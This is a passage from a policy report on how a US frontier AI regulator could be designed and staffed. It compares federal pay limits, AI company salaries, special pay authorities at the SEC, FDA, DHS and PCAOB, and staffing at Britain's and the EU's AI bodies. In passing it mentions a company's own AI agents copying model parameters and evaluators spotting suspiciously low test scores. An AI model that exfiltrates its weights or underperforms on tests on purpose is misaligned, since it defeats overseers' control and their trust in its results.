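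Fixed numbers and lists are the simplest protection, but they prevent the agency from dealing with a danger that Congress didn't foresee. It seems better to give the agency discretion but make its decisions easier to challenge. The statute should list the factors officials may consider and forbid them to consider a company's politics, public statements or other disputes with the government. It could also require the agency to run the same tests on every model of similar ability before it restricts one, so that a company that had been singled out could point to a rival with the same score.

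Officials should also have to give written reasons when they make a decision. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so government lawyers can't defend it later with new ones. If the evidence is classified, a judge can read it in private.

An appeal has to be fast, because a blocked model may be obsolete by the time an ordinary lawsuit ends. Congress could let an emergency order take effect at once but expire after 14 days unless a court extends it. Federal judges already work within a similar limit when they issue temporary restraining orders without hearing from the other side. Judges know little about AI, though, and might defer to the agency whenever it cites a risk of biological weapons. A few independent technical advisers would help the court evaluate such claims.

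Expiry dates work better on individual orders and rules than on the regulator's authority, which Congress might fail to renew. An order to suspend a model could lapse after 90 days unless the agency tests the model again and finds that the danger remains. Officials would have to keep justifying the restriction, and the company wouldn't have to prove that they acted in bad faith for the order to end.

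All of these protections take staff time. Most of the people who can explain to a judge why a model is dangerous would otherwise be testing the next model, so a small agency with demanding procedures might seldom use its strongest powers. Adding these protections will make the regulator fairer, but it will also weaken the regulator unless Congress funds more experts.

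## Working out what staff the regulator needs and what the companies pay them

The number of technical experts Congress has to fund depends on how much of the regulator's work needs them. A lot of the work is ordinary regulation, which lawyers and inspectors from other agencies could learn to do for AI. Some of it needs people who have trained or tested frontier models themselves, and most of those people earn far more than the top federal salary.

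### From monitoring AI to regulating it

Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an early description of the technical work in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They wanted governments to measure what AI systems can do often enough to notice changes. Officials would follow scores on standard tests, count research papers, record harms and track who controls the computing power. One example they wanted governments to follow was a 2019 NIST study of more than a hundred face recognition systems, which found that accuracy differed markedly between demographic groups.

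Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should set the goals and keep the main data and tools in-house, but could pay universities and companies to do some of the work. If governments did enough of it themselves, they would have officials who understood the technology and could advise other departments. Whittlestone and Clark worried most that a measurement body would produce results policymakers couldn't use, so they recommended starting with small projects that met a clear policy need.

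Good data analysts could do most of this with help from a few machine learning researchers, partly because Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to companies. Officials would test only what an ordinary customer could buy. A frontier regulator can't work that way if some dangers arise before release. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should make developers report model capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, because a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It also notes that standard tests often miss important abilities. Officials therefore have to judge private evidence as well as collect public scores, and judging that evidence is much easier for someone who has produced it at a developer.

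Whittlestone and Clark predicted that, without better monitoring, new AI systems would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried lawmaking. Policymakers were surprised in spring 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks. According to the think tank IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later. The United States already had a testing body, CAISI, so founding one is not enough to prevent such surprises.

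### Which jobs need frontier specialists

Designing a test for an AI model and interpreting the result require expertise, though running the test can be fairly routine. Evaluators usually give the model tools and instructions, known as scaffolding, and its score can depend heavily on the quality of this scaffolding. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning, as IFP points out, to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty. A specialist who has done this at a developer will probably recognise a suspiciously low score sooner than a newcomer. Tests on biological weapons also need biologists, and hacking tests need people who can break into computers. Ordinary software engineers can build most of the systems that run the tests.

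IFP expects CAISI to need the most engineers at the start because it thinks finished tests can run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic, since a test provides little information once every new model passes it, and some developers may have trained their models on its questions.

Checking a company's security is mostly a job for security engineers. They need to find out whether a thief, a spy or one of the company's own AI agents could copy a model's parameters, since anyone who has them can run the model. People who have protected banks or cloud services already know most of what they need for this work, though at least one colleague should know how developers organise training.

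Safety reports are easy to misread. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A statistician could work that out, but it probably takes a specialist to know that real attackers improve their wording as they go, or to notice that the report leaves out a test that developers normally run. Generalists can do the slower work of comparing each report with the company's earlier promises.

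To look into incidents, the regulator needs experienced investigators who can secure records before someone deletes them and interview employees who are afraid of losing their jobs. It needs lawyers to make sure that a court will accept the evidence. It also needs technical specialists when it has to work out from the logs what the model did and whether the developer could have prevented it.

Lawyers and economists would write most of a rule, but they would need a specialist to look for gaps in it. A lawyer could draft the 10^26 threshold carefully without realising how soon it would miss capable models.

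A regulator with strong powers would probably employ more lawyers, inspectors and engineers than specialists in frontier AI. But a few specialists would have to contribute to nearly everything it did, so losing them would do more harm than losing the same number of other staff.

### CAISI's staff and workload

CAISI is the obvious place to start building such a staff, but it is small. In July 2026 Transformer reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had more than three times as many people. UK AISI advertises over 100 technical staff, so CAISI probably had a few dozen employees. ABC News called CAISI "tiny" in November and mentioned departures, but gave no number.

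CAISI has few staff, but their quality partly makes up for it. According to Transformer, CAISI's technical staff are widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on getting language models to behave as intended.

CAISI has six teams, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, a recruitment page last updated on 30 September 2026. Four work on chemistry and biology, hacking, the security of AI agents, and the general abilities of American and foreign models. The other two study how people use AI in practice and manage relations with companies and universities. The administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks, including research, voluntary standards and analysis of foreign competition. CAISI has also agreed to support tests of AI products that federal agencies buy. The Next Web's *Head of America's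 AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) concluded that every new release widens the gap between what companies ship and what the government can realistically check.

None of CAISI's teams writes binding rules, enforces them or inspects companies, so a regulator built on CAISI would have to add whole departments. According to the recruitment page, none of the six teams was hiring that autumn, so even specialists willing to accept a federal salary had no regular post to apply for.

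### What the government can pay

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule (GS), a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. Pay is higher in expensive cities, but the law caps it at the fourth of five levels on the Executive Schedule, the pay table for senior political appointees. In 2026 the cap is $197,200, up from $195,200 in 2025. In San Francisco, where CAISI has an office, employees in the top grade hit the cap within the first few steps, so later steps don't raise their pay.

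*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, gives a higher figure, saying that federal pay scales "top out around $250,000". That was about what cabinet secretaries, who are at the highest level of the Executive Schedule, earned in 2025. It was also about the most a GS employee could receive that year in salary, bonuses and awards combined. Both figures are $253,100 in 2026.

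A GS employee on $197,200 who received a 25% bonus would get $246,500 in total. With special approval the bonus can be 50%, bringing the total to $295,800, but the employee could receive only $253,100 of that in the same year. An agency can't promise every recruit a large bonus every year, so $197,200 is the better figure to compare with a company's salary. Some agencies have special authority to pay more.

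### What AI companies pay

The America First Policy Institute also cites median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies, based on data from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their pay. The GS ceiling is about two-fifths of that. The people who report their pay aren't a random sample, but other evidence also suggests a large gap.

The Wall Street Journal calculated from OpenAI's financial data that its stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A few very large awards can pull the average well above what a typical employee gets. Anthropic commonly advertised research engineer jobs that year with salaries of more than $300,000, not counting stock. Google DeepMind often advertised American jobs with salary ranges that fell between $150,000 and $300,000, plus a bonus and stock. The government could match some of those salaries, but it can't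 offer stock.

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have to disclose their median employee's total pay. For 2024, Meta reported about $417,000 and Alphabet about $332,000. Both figures include sales and administrative staff, so the median for AI researchers is probably much higher.

Stock is also why two people with similar jobs can have very different pay. It usually vests over about four years, so employees receive it in instalments and lose the rest if they leave. A new engineer granted $1.6 million of stock over four years would receive $400,000 a year at the original price, but $800,000 a year if the company doubled in value soon afterwards. In early 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion and widely expected it to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune (2026). This gave employees with unvested stock an unusually strong reason to stay.

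The offers that make headlines are much larger. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta reportedly agreed to pay one young researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years, and newspapers reported an offer to another, Andrew Tulloch, that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed the description of Tulloch's offer. These cases, which advocates of higher federal pay like to cite, involve a handful of people whom rival companies were competing to hire. A regulator doesn't need those people in particular. It would mostly have to compete with the pay of experienced evaluators, who might earn anything from about $400,000 to well over $1 million a year including stock.

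### The cost of 100 specialists

A simple estimate adds 30% to salaries for benefits and overheads:

annual cost = number of staff × salary × 1.3

For 100 specialists, this gives $26 million a year at $200,000 each, $52 million at $400,000 and $130 million at $1 million. For comparison, one F-35 fighter jet costs roughly $84 million, according to IFP.

The 30% is probably too low for a federal laboratory. IFP adds 80%, based on NIST's accounts, so an employee on $195,200 costs the government about $350,000. At that rate, 100 people on $200,000 would cost $36 million. But adding 80% to a salary of $1 million would overstate the cost, because an office and a security guard cost the same whatever the employee earns. If overheads are about $155,000 a person at any salary, 100 people on $1 million would cost $115.5 million, which is less than the simple estimate. Some benefits do rise with pay,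 so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

The largest omission is computing. IFP budgets for it separately, at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, which would be between $2 million and $3 million for 100 people on $200,000. Serious testing could easily cost more. If the regulator has 200 difficult tasks, lets a model attempt each one ten times with each of five kinds of scaffolding, and pays $100 per attempt, testing that model takes 10,000 attempts and costs $1 million. Testing two models a month would cost $24 million a year, nearly as much as the simple estimate for the 100 specialists.

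Developers might let the regulator use their models for free, but it would still have to pay to run open-weight ones. Classified tests can't run on an ordinary rented server, and *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for an enlarged CAISI, calls for dedicated high-security computing facilities.

The estimate leaves out most of the other staff too. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, so 100 specialists would need 10 to 17 more people to manage money, recruitment and briefings. The regulator would also need lawyers, inspectors and investigators. Most of them would cost less per person than the specialists, but in a regulator with real powers they could outnumber them.

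### Obstacles other than pay

The average federal hire took about 100 days in 2023, while an AI company can make an offer within a couple of weeks. The government's personnel office is letting agencies skip much of the usual ranking of candidates for AI posts until 2028, which speeds up the choice but not the rest of the process. The application itself can also put people off. For one CAISI research post, NIST accepted applications only through the government's jobs website, required applicants to list the hours they had worked in each earlier job, and told them it would read only the first two pages of a résumé.

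Many of the best candidates can't apply, because CAISI employs only US citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that only 37% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States. Some of the others will have become citizens since, but the rule excludes a large part of the field.

Anyone who works on classified tests also needs a security clearance, and a top secret clearance typically took around eight months in late 2024. ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* describes clearances as a bottleneck and proposes that the government clear outside experts before it needs them. A new employee could do unclassified work while waiting, but most people would not want to be excluded from important meetings for their first eight months.

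Degree rules mainly affect younger recruits and people with unusual careers. ARI's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* explains that an engineer without a master's degree typically can't enter above grade GS-7, at about $55,000. It gives the hypothetical example of a graduate with two years' experience who has an offer of $145,000 from a middling technology firm. Even a large rise in the GS ceiling wouldn't help her, because she would start far below it. AI companies care less about formal qualifications. For example, Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who pioneered the study of what happens inside neural networks, has no university degree.

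Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to relax. A federal criminal statute forbids officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, with an exemption for small holdings of publicly traded stock. An official who kept $2 million of Anthropic stock couldn't test Anthropic's models, and probably couldn't test OpenAI's either, since holding back a rival's release might make the stock more valuable. New officials also normally have to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year, and there are so few frontier developers that matters involving any one of them are a large part of the work.

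The government can let new officials postpone capital gains tax when they have to sell shares. But it can't help with unvested stock, and shares in a private company may be hard to sell quickly. Requiring officials to sell their shares keeps some good people out of the regulator. Congress should probably keep the requirement anyway, because an official who stands to gain millions from a release shouldn't decide whether it is safe.

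Federal jobs used to make up for lower pay with security, but since 2025 they have offered much less of it. Early that year the Trump administration dismissed roughly 25,000 probationary employees. Most were in their first year or two in a post, so recently hired technologists were among the easiest to remove. The administration also closed 18F, a team of engineers and designers who built software for federal agencies. In October, Axios reported another round of layoffs at the Commerce Department, including at NIST, but a judge temporarily blocked them. The White House's filing gave a total of about 600 and a department official gave about 440, a discrepancy unlikely to reassure engineers who are thinking of joining.

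Burns, who lost the job of leading CAISI after four days, had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country to take it, according to Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration. That may discourage other researchers from leaving well-paid jobs for the agency. Transformer suggests that establishing CAISI in law might help it attract people by making it more stable, but a statute wouldn't by itself protect anyone's job.

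### What attracts specialists to government

Some specialists will accept lower pay because they think the work is important. In its job advertisements, UK AISI stresses its mission, computing resources, priority access to the best models and direct role in informing policymakers. It has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind this way, although it also pays some staff above the normal civil service scale. CAISI similarly describes itself as a "startup within government".

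The government is probably best placed to attract staff by offering access. A researcher at one company sees that company's unreleased models, whereas a CAISI evaluator may see those of several, along with classified information about how hackers and foreign governments use AI models. But the work is much less appealing if nobody acts on the results, and CAISI had little influence on the decisions about Mythos. The administration's limits on publication hurt CAISI's staff as well as the public, because researchers build their reputations on published work, and two years of secret reports could make it harder to get the next job.

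Some people in the industry will put their convictions before money. Researcher Jacob Coxon told Axios that he resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns, two months before his stock would have started to vest. He didn't leave for a government job, and there are no figures on how many of his colleagues would give up stock as he did. But a regulator that needs a few dozen specialists can hire enough of them even if nearly everyone in the industry turns it down.

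### How much pay matters

There is little direct evidence on which obstacle matters most. ARI cites a RAND study that interviewed private-sector recruiting experts, who agreed emphatically that federal pay is too low. One said their company paid software engineers more than any GS-15 employee or senior federal executive could legally earn. Recruiters know a lot about people who choose companies but may know less about those who would consider government and give up for reasons other than pay.

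Federal pay doesn't put everyone off, though. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that hires technologists for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, for cohorts of 1,000. But expressing interest takes little effort, and few of the people who did so are likely to have trained a frontier model.

Large American law firms pay new graduates about $225,000, more than the GS ceiling, yet the Justice Department has for decades recruited lawyers who could have taken those jobs. Government experience often makes a lawyer more valuable to a firm later, but an AI researcher might become less valuable after two years away from the newest training methods, unless the government work is equally advanced.

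The best causal evidence comes from Mexico, where the government recruited 350 community development workers in 2011. The economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi randomly assigned the salary advertised at each recruitment site. The higher salary, 5,000 pesos a month instead of 3,750, attracted applicants who were more able and made people more likely to accept an offer. It didn't attract people who cared less about public service. This is good evidence against the worry that higher pay would fill a regulator with people who only want money, although we can't infer much from a one-third raise in Mexico about a pay gap of several hundred thousand dollars.

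An engineer who earns $600,000 would give up about $800,000 before tax by working for two years at the GS ceiling, and possibly a lot of unvested stock. Most people with a mortgage and children won't do that, however much they care about the work. If the regulator paid $400,000, the loss would be half as large, and many more might consider it. By the simple estimate, paying 100 specialists that much would cost Congress another $26 million a year. Higher pay wouldn't have kept Burns in his job, though, and Gailmard and Patty's point about insecure posts would still apply to the people a bigger salary attracts.

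## Setting pay outside the civil service scale

An agency on the General Schedule can't offer an AI specialist $400,000, however large its budget. To do so, it needs a special pay authority, a statutory permission to pay certain staff more than the standard scale allows. Congress has granted many of these, mostly to one agency at a time, and some have worked much better than others.

### What the statute has to settle

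A special pay authority defines who qualifies and caps their pay. It may also limit the number of posts and how long the agency can use it. CAISI's parent body, NIST, already has one. *Hiring critical technical experts*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets the Commerce Secretary appoint scientists, engineers and other professionals to NIST outside the usual hiring and pay rules. They can earn up to the vice president's official salary, about $292,000 in 2026, which is nearly 50% above the GS ceiling.

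But NIST, which has thousands of employees, can use the authority for only 15 people. The authority also expires on 9 August 2027 (U.S. Code, 2024), so a specialist offered a job that spring might reasonably ask what happens afterwards. Paying all 15 the maximum instead of the GS ceiling costs only about $1.4 million a year before overheads, so Congress probably set the limit to stop the exception from spreading rather than mainly to save money.

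The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill with two sponsors from each party, would raise the limit to 30 posts and extend the authority to the end of 2035. Thirty well-paid specialists would make a big difference to a body of CAISI's size if none went to the rest of NIST, but a regulator with 100 such specialists would need a different law.

Congress sometimes allows more posts at a lower salary. *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel* lets the Energy Department appoint up to 60 people, with basic pay of up to level II of the Executive Schedule, $228,000 in 2026. Other agencies have to ask for their own exceptions. In August a senator introduced the *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* (2026) to help the Bureau of Industry and Security attract "highly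 qualified experts".

The main American authorities differ in nearly every term:

| Authority | Who qualifies | Pay ceiling | Posts | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank regulators (1989) and SEC (2002) | All staff | None in the statute, but the agencies must seek comparable pay | No limit | None |
| Homeland Security (2014) | Cybersecurity specialists | Normally the vice president's salary | No limit | None |
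| FDA (2016) | Scientific, technical and professional staff, at first only for medical products | $400,000, the president's salary | No limit | None |
| NIST (2022) | Scientists, engineers and other professionals | The vice president's salary | 15 | August 2027 |

### Bank regulators and the SEC

Congress freed the main bank regulators from the General Schedule in 1989, after hundreds of savings and loan associations had failed. Each regulator sets its own pay scale but has to seek comparability with the others. This requirement discourages them from bidding for one another's examiners, but it also gives the others a reason to raise pay when one does.

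The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stayed on the standard scale for another 13 years. GAO reported in 2001 that about a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Turnover among its lawyers, accountants and examiners was about 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate for similar jobs across the government. In January 2002 Congress let the SEC match the bank regulators' pay. The White House left the money for the raises out of its next budget, and they didn't start until May.

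Turnover at the SEC then fell a lot. This is probably the best American evidence that higher pay helps a regulator keep its professionals. But the technology bust was making private jobs scarcer at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from pay.

Even with better staff retention, the SEC missed Bernard Madoff's enormous Ponzi scheme when it examined or investigated his firm in 2004, 2005 and 2006, all after the raises. Its inspector general put much of the blame on inexperienced teams who didn't check Madoff's answers with third parties. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it paid well but hired people who had never tested a frontier model.

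Above-scale pay doesn't fill every post either. After Signature Bank in New York failed in March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation reviewed its own supervision of the bank. It found that on average about 40% of its posts for examining large banks in New York had been vacant or temporarily filled since 2020. Those examiners could earn more than on the General Schedule, but they worked in the same city as the country's biggest banks. A regulator with an office in San Francisco would have the same difficulty.

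### The FDA under the Cures Act

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 is a closer model for an AI regulator, because it covers scientists whom a wealthy industry also recruits. It lets the FDA pay up to $400,000 and hire without posting jobs on the government's website. When GAO published *FDA Workforce* in 2022, only staff who supported the regulation of medical products qualified, so a toxicologist who worked only on food did not.

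In January 2021 the highest ordinary pay band under the act reached $235,553 in Washington, 37% above the General Schedule's top grade. The highest executive band reached $400,000, about twice what executives could earn under the usual rules. These salaries were still below private-sector pay. In the FDA's analysis of 2019 data, the midpoint salary for a supervisory regulatory lawyer was 10% below the median for an equivalent private job, and the difference was larger in the higher bands.

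The FDA told Congress that it did not use the authority until February 2018, 14 months after the act passed. It had 379 employees on the new scale by the end of September 2020 and 1,150 a year later, about 6% of its workforce. Most of the employees in an earlier count already worked for the agency when they moved to the new scale. The act therefore seems to have helped the FDA keep staff more than recruit them.

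The effect of the FDA's Cures Act pay scale on retention is hard to measure. Officials told GAO that retention had improved since 2018, but that the uncertain economy and full-time telework during the pandemic may have contributed. The FDA had no measure that could separate these causes. Vacancy figures don't isolate the effect of the pay scale either. According to RAPS (2018), a professional society for regulatory specialists, vacancies at the FDA's drug centre fell from more than 900 in May 2016 to 650 in July 2017. The FDA had not yet used the new pay scale by then.

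The freedom to write its own job descriptions may have helped the FDA as much as the money did. Under the ordinary rules, pharmacologists needed a set number of chemistry credits, and some people with relevant doctorates hadn't taken enough chemistry as undergraduates. The Cures Act let the FDA hire them anyway. An AI regulator would gain even more from this freedom, since some excellent AI researchers have no degree.

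The new scale also caused resentment. Officials at two of the three medical centres said it was starting to create pay disparities and competition between parts of the agency, and a consultant found that staff suspected other centres of poaching. The centre that regulates vaccines and other biological products limited its use of the scale for fear of being unable to afford the salaries in later years. Hiring managers also had to document why each candidate was "outstanding", which took time.

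An agency may also leave its special pay authority unused. The Cures Act enlarged a separate scheme for senior biomedical scientists from 500 posts to 2,000 and raised its pay ceiling to $400,000. RAPS reported that when GAO checked, the health department hadn't yet used the new provisions to recruit or retain any scientists.

### Homeland Security's cyber talent system

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took much longer than the FDA. In 2014, Congress let it design a separate personnel system for cybersecurity staff, and the department launched that system, the Cyber Talent Management System, in 2021. ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* gives an early count of 345 job offers and 189 employees. The first hire took six months. Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, admitted that both the launch and the initial hiring had been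 too slow.

The department had expected about 2,000 hires. It has made only several hundred, according to its inspector general, as reported in FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*. The inspector general attributed the difficulty in hiring technical staff to inconsistent hiring practices, complicated security clearances and the remaining pay gap with private companies. The programme reported that 94% of its recruits stayed for two years, which is excellent, but the system was only about three years old, so the figure can cover only the earliest hires.

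While the department built the new system, its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) paid more than $138 million in retention bonuses between 2020 and 2024, The Record reported. Auditors couldn't trace all of the money because the personnel office hadn't kept records of who received what. At least 240 ineligible people in a support office got between $21,000 and $25,000 a year each, according to FedManager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA*. Together, those payments come to at least $5 million a year. CISA told Cybersecurity Dive that it would end the bonuses and rely on the talent system.

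Congress could let an AI regulator adopt the FDA's or the SEC's pay bands on the day it opens and change them later, so that it wouldn't have to design a personnel system from scratch. The trouble with the bonuses suggests that the statute should also require the regulator to publish how many people are in each band and what jobs they do.

### Near-private pay at the accounting board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, as a private non-profit corporation under the SEC's supervision. Its employees aren't civil servants, and the founding statute lets it pay them salaries comparable to those in private accounting and self-regulatory jobs.

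The board used that freedom immediately. In January 2003 its members set their own pay at $452,000 and the chair's at $560,000, when the U.S. president earned $400,000. Members of Congress complained, but the salaries kept rising, to about $547,000 for a member and $673,000 for the chair. The board also hired hundreds of experienced auditors as inspectors, which it could hardly have done at General Schedule pay.

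This arrangement lasted for more than 20 years. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC, where former board employees could earn no more than comparable SEC staff. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it broke the rules for budget bills. The SEC then cut the chair's salary for 2026 by about half and the other members' by about two-fifths. Critics also objected to the board's overlap with the SEC, among other things, but the salaries were easy to attack.

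Pay close to private-sector levels did not prevent leaks at the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former employees passed confidential lists of planned inspections to KPMG, one of the firms the board inspects. Some had taken jobs at KPMG, and another hoped to. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leaks and over cheating by its staff on training exams. An AI regulator would hold information at least as valuable to the companies it tests, so it would need rules on where staff can work after they leave, whatever it paid them.

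The board members' salaries drew most of the criticism, although inspectors do most of the technical work. An AI regulator could avoid some of that criticism by keeping its heads on the Executive Schedule and paying only specialists more. The SEC does this, and its chair earns less than many of its lawyers.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has built what is probably the largest government team of AI testers while paying far less than top company salaries. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement with a September 2026 deadline, lists five pay levels, from £65,000 to £75,000 at the lowest to £145,000 at the highest. At $1.30 to the pound, the maximum is about $188,500, slightly less than the American GS ceiling.

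The institute reaches these figures by adding a "technical allowance" to a normal civil service salary, which lets it pay specialists more without changing the civil service grades. At the highest level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, which nearly doubles the pay. The government also contributes 28.97% of the base towards a pension, but nothing on the allowance.

The maximum salary has risen by only 7% in the three years since the institute opened. Its first advertisements, in November 2023, offered between £85,000 and £135,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. The increase is probably less than inflation, and much less than the rise in what AI companies pay.

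The AI Security Institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its advertisement for one of its two leaders at a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. The advertisement lists the staff's work, including tests of models before release, a free evaluation tool called Inspect, and grants of more than £27 million to over 60 research teams. A minister told Parliament in March that the institute's tests had found many vulnerabilities in companies' models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is the government's account of its own work, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents also credit the institute with several discoveries.

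The UK's AI Security Institute has lost some of its senior scientists. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes Geoffrey Irving as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as the former research director. The institute doesn't seem to publish a turnover rate, so it is hard to say whether junior researchers leave often. For a testing body, two or three years of a very good scientist's work may still be well worth the salary. Short stays would be more of a problem for a regulator, whose staff have to remember what a developer promised in an earlier case.

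HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an extra £120 million for the institute. A researcher on £110,000 costs about £128,000 including pension, so 100 of them cost £12.8 million a year before other overheads. The new money alone would pay for such a team for about nine years, though computing and research grants will probably use up much of it.

The institute has several advantages besides pay. It can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, while CAISI can hire only US citizens. Some of its roles don't need security vetting. Its staff can publish, and they work near the centre of government. In July a minister said the institute would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. Private salaries are also lower in London than in San Francisco, so a similar American institute offering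 the same pay would probably attract fewer people.

The British case is still evidence against the claim that a government must offer close to $1 million to employ serious AI researchers. It is weaker evidence about regulators, because the institute has no power to block a model and companies have little reason to fight its findings in court.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers but fewer testers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or take it off the European market. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The whole office has more than a hundred staff, but many of them work on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act.

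The office hires its specialists on the EU's standard grades. Many are contract staff, whose basic pay runs from a little over €4,000 a month to roughly €9,000, depending on their experience. They pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, which makes the pay better than it looks, but it is still far below what companies offer. These contracts can last at most six years, after which the office may have to replace someone who knows its cases.

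European regulators were already having trouble hiring AI experts in 2024. Reuters found that EU bodies, including the AI Office, were offering about $65,000 for AI posts. Italy's data protection authority had tried to hire four AI experts after it temporarily blocked ChatGPT, but a dozen candidates withdrew over pay and other issues. Dragoș Tudorache, who oversaw the drafting of the AI Act in the European Parliament, predicted that the biggest problem would be "enforcement and getting people for this".

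He seems to have been right about the numbers, but low pay may not be the main cause, since the Commission also decides how many posts to create. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article by AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030. For now, according to the article, officials will probably act mostly on complaints.

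The office has started work anyway, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A small team of lawyers and specialists can send such requests, but if a developer insists that its model is safe, the office will need people who can check, and 36 evaluators would have trouble doing that for several companies at once.

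### Experiments on public pay

Some people worry that higher salaries would attract the wrong staff. Researchers can't tell from the history of these agencies whether this is true, because Congress tends to raise pay when an agency is already struggling and other things are changing too. Economists have tested the idea by randomly varying the rewards in job advertisements.

In Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi's experiment in Mexico (2013), the higher salary drew abler applicants who cared no less about public service. These applicants had earned about a fifth more in their previous jobs and did better on an intelligence test. The economists also chose at random who received an offer, so they could measure acceptance separately. The higher salary raised the acceptance rate from roughly 43% to 58%.

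Erika Deserranno (2019) found less encouraging results in Uganda, where a charity was recruiting village health promoters, a job that was new to the area. She varied whether the advertisements quoted the low end, the average or the high end of what existing promoters earned. Quoting higher earnings attracted more applicants and made posts easier to fill, but it also made people think the job did less for the community and put off the most public-spirited candidates. The most public-spirited recruits stayed longer and performed better.

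An experiment in Zambia by Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues (2020) helps to reconcile the two. Advertisements for health workers stressed either service to the community or the chance of a career. The career version attracted weaker candidates who were less public-spirited, which lowered the average, but the strongest applicants it added cared just as much about helping people. The health service mostly hired these stronger applicants, and child malnutrition fell by 25% in the areas where they worked, compared with the other areas. Higher rewards therefore seem fairly safe if the employer can tell good candidates from bad ones, which is another reason for a regulator to hire a few experts first and let them choose the rest.

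Deserranno's result in Uganda depends on people learning about an unfamiliar job from its pay. AI specialists already know what a safety regulator is for and that companies pay more. They would still see a salary of $300,000 as a sacrifice, so the effect would probably be weak among them. The Mexican result may not carry over well either. In Mexico, a raise of a third could lift the job's pay above what an applicant earned elsewhere, but Congress is unlikely to allow a salary that would do the same for an engineer earning $600,000.

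### Fairness and public anger

Under a special scale, an evaluator can earn $380,000 while a lawyer at the same agency who works just as hard earns $190,000. The FDA's experience suggests that this will cause resentment. A well-paid AI regulator might also draw specialists away from CISA or the NSA, which need them too. Congress could limit such losses with a comparability rule like the bank regulators', covering everyone in government who tests AI models. It should also move CAISI's present staff onto the new scale at once, because otherwise the people who accepted low pay out of conviction would earn less than the newcomers they train.

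Some unfairness will remain, but the government already accepts it for doctors. GAO's list of FDA pay schemes includes one for physicians and dentists that goes up to $400,000. Hospitals would otherwise hire nearly all of them, and the same reasoning applies to AI specialists.

Public anger over high salaries is harder to predict. The president's salary of $400,000 is more than six times what a typical full-time American worker earns. In 2020 President Trump called the pay of the Tennessee Valley Authority's chief executive, about $8 million, "ridiculous", although the authority, a federal power company, pays its staff from electricity sales. Federal doctors' salaries rarely cause such arguments. The president's salary is probably a sensible ceiling for an AI regulator's staff, since voters understand that limit and Congress has used it before. High salaries will look worse if the regulator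 misses something important, as the SEC did with Madoff's fraud.

### How much of the gap to close

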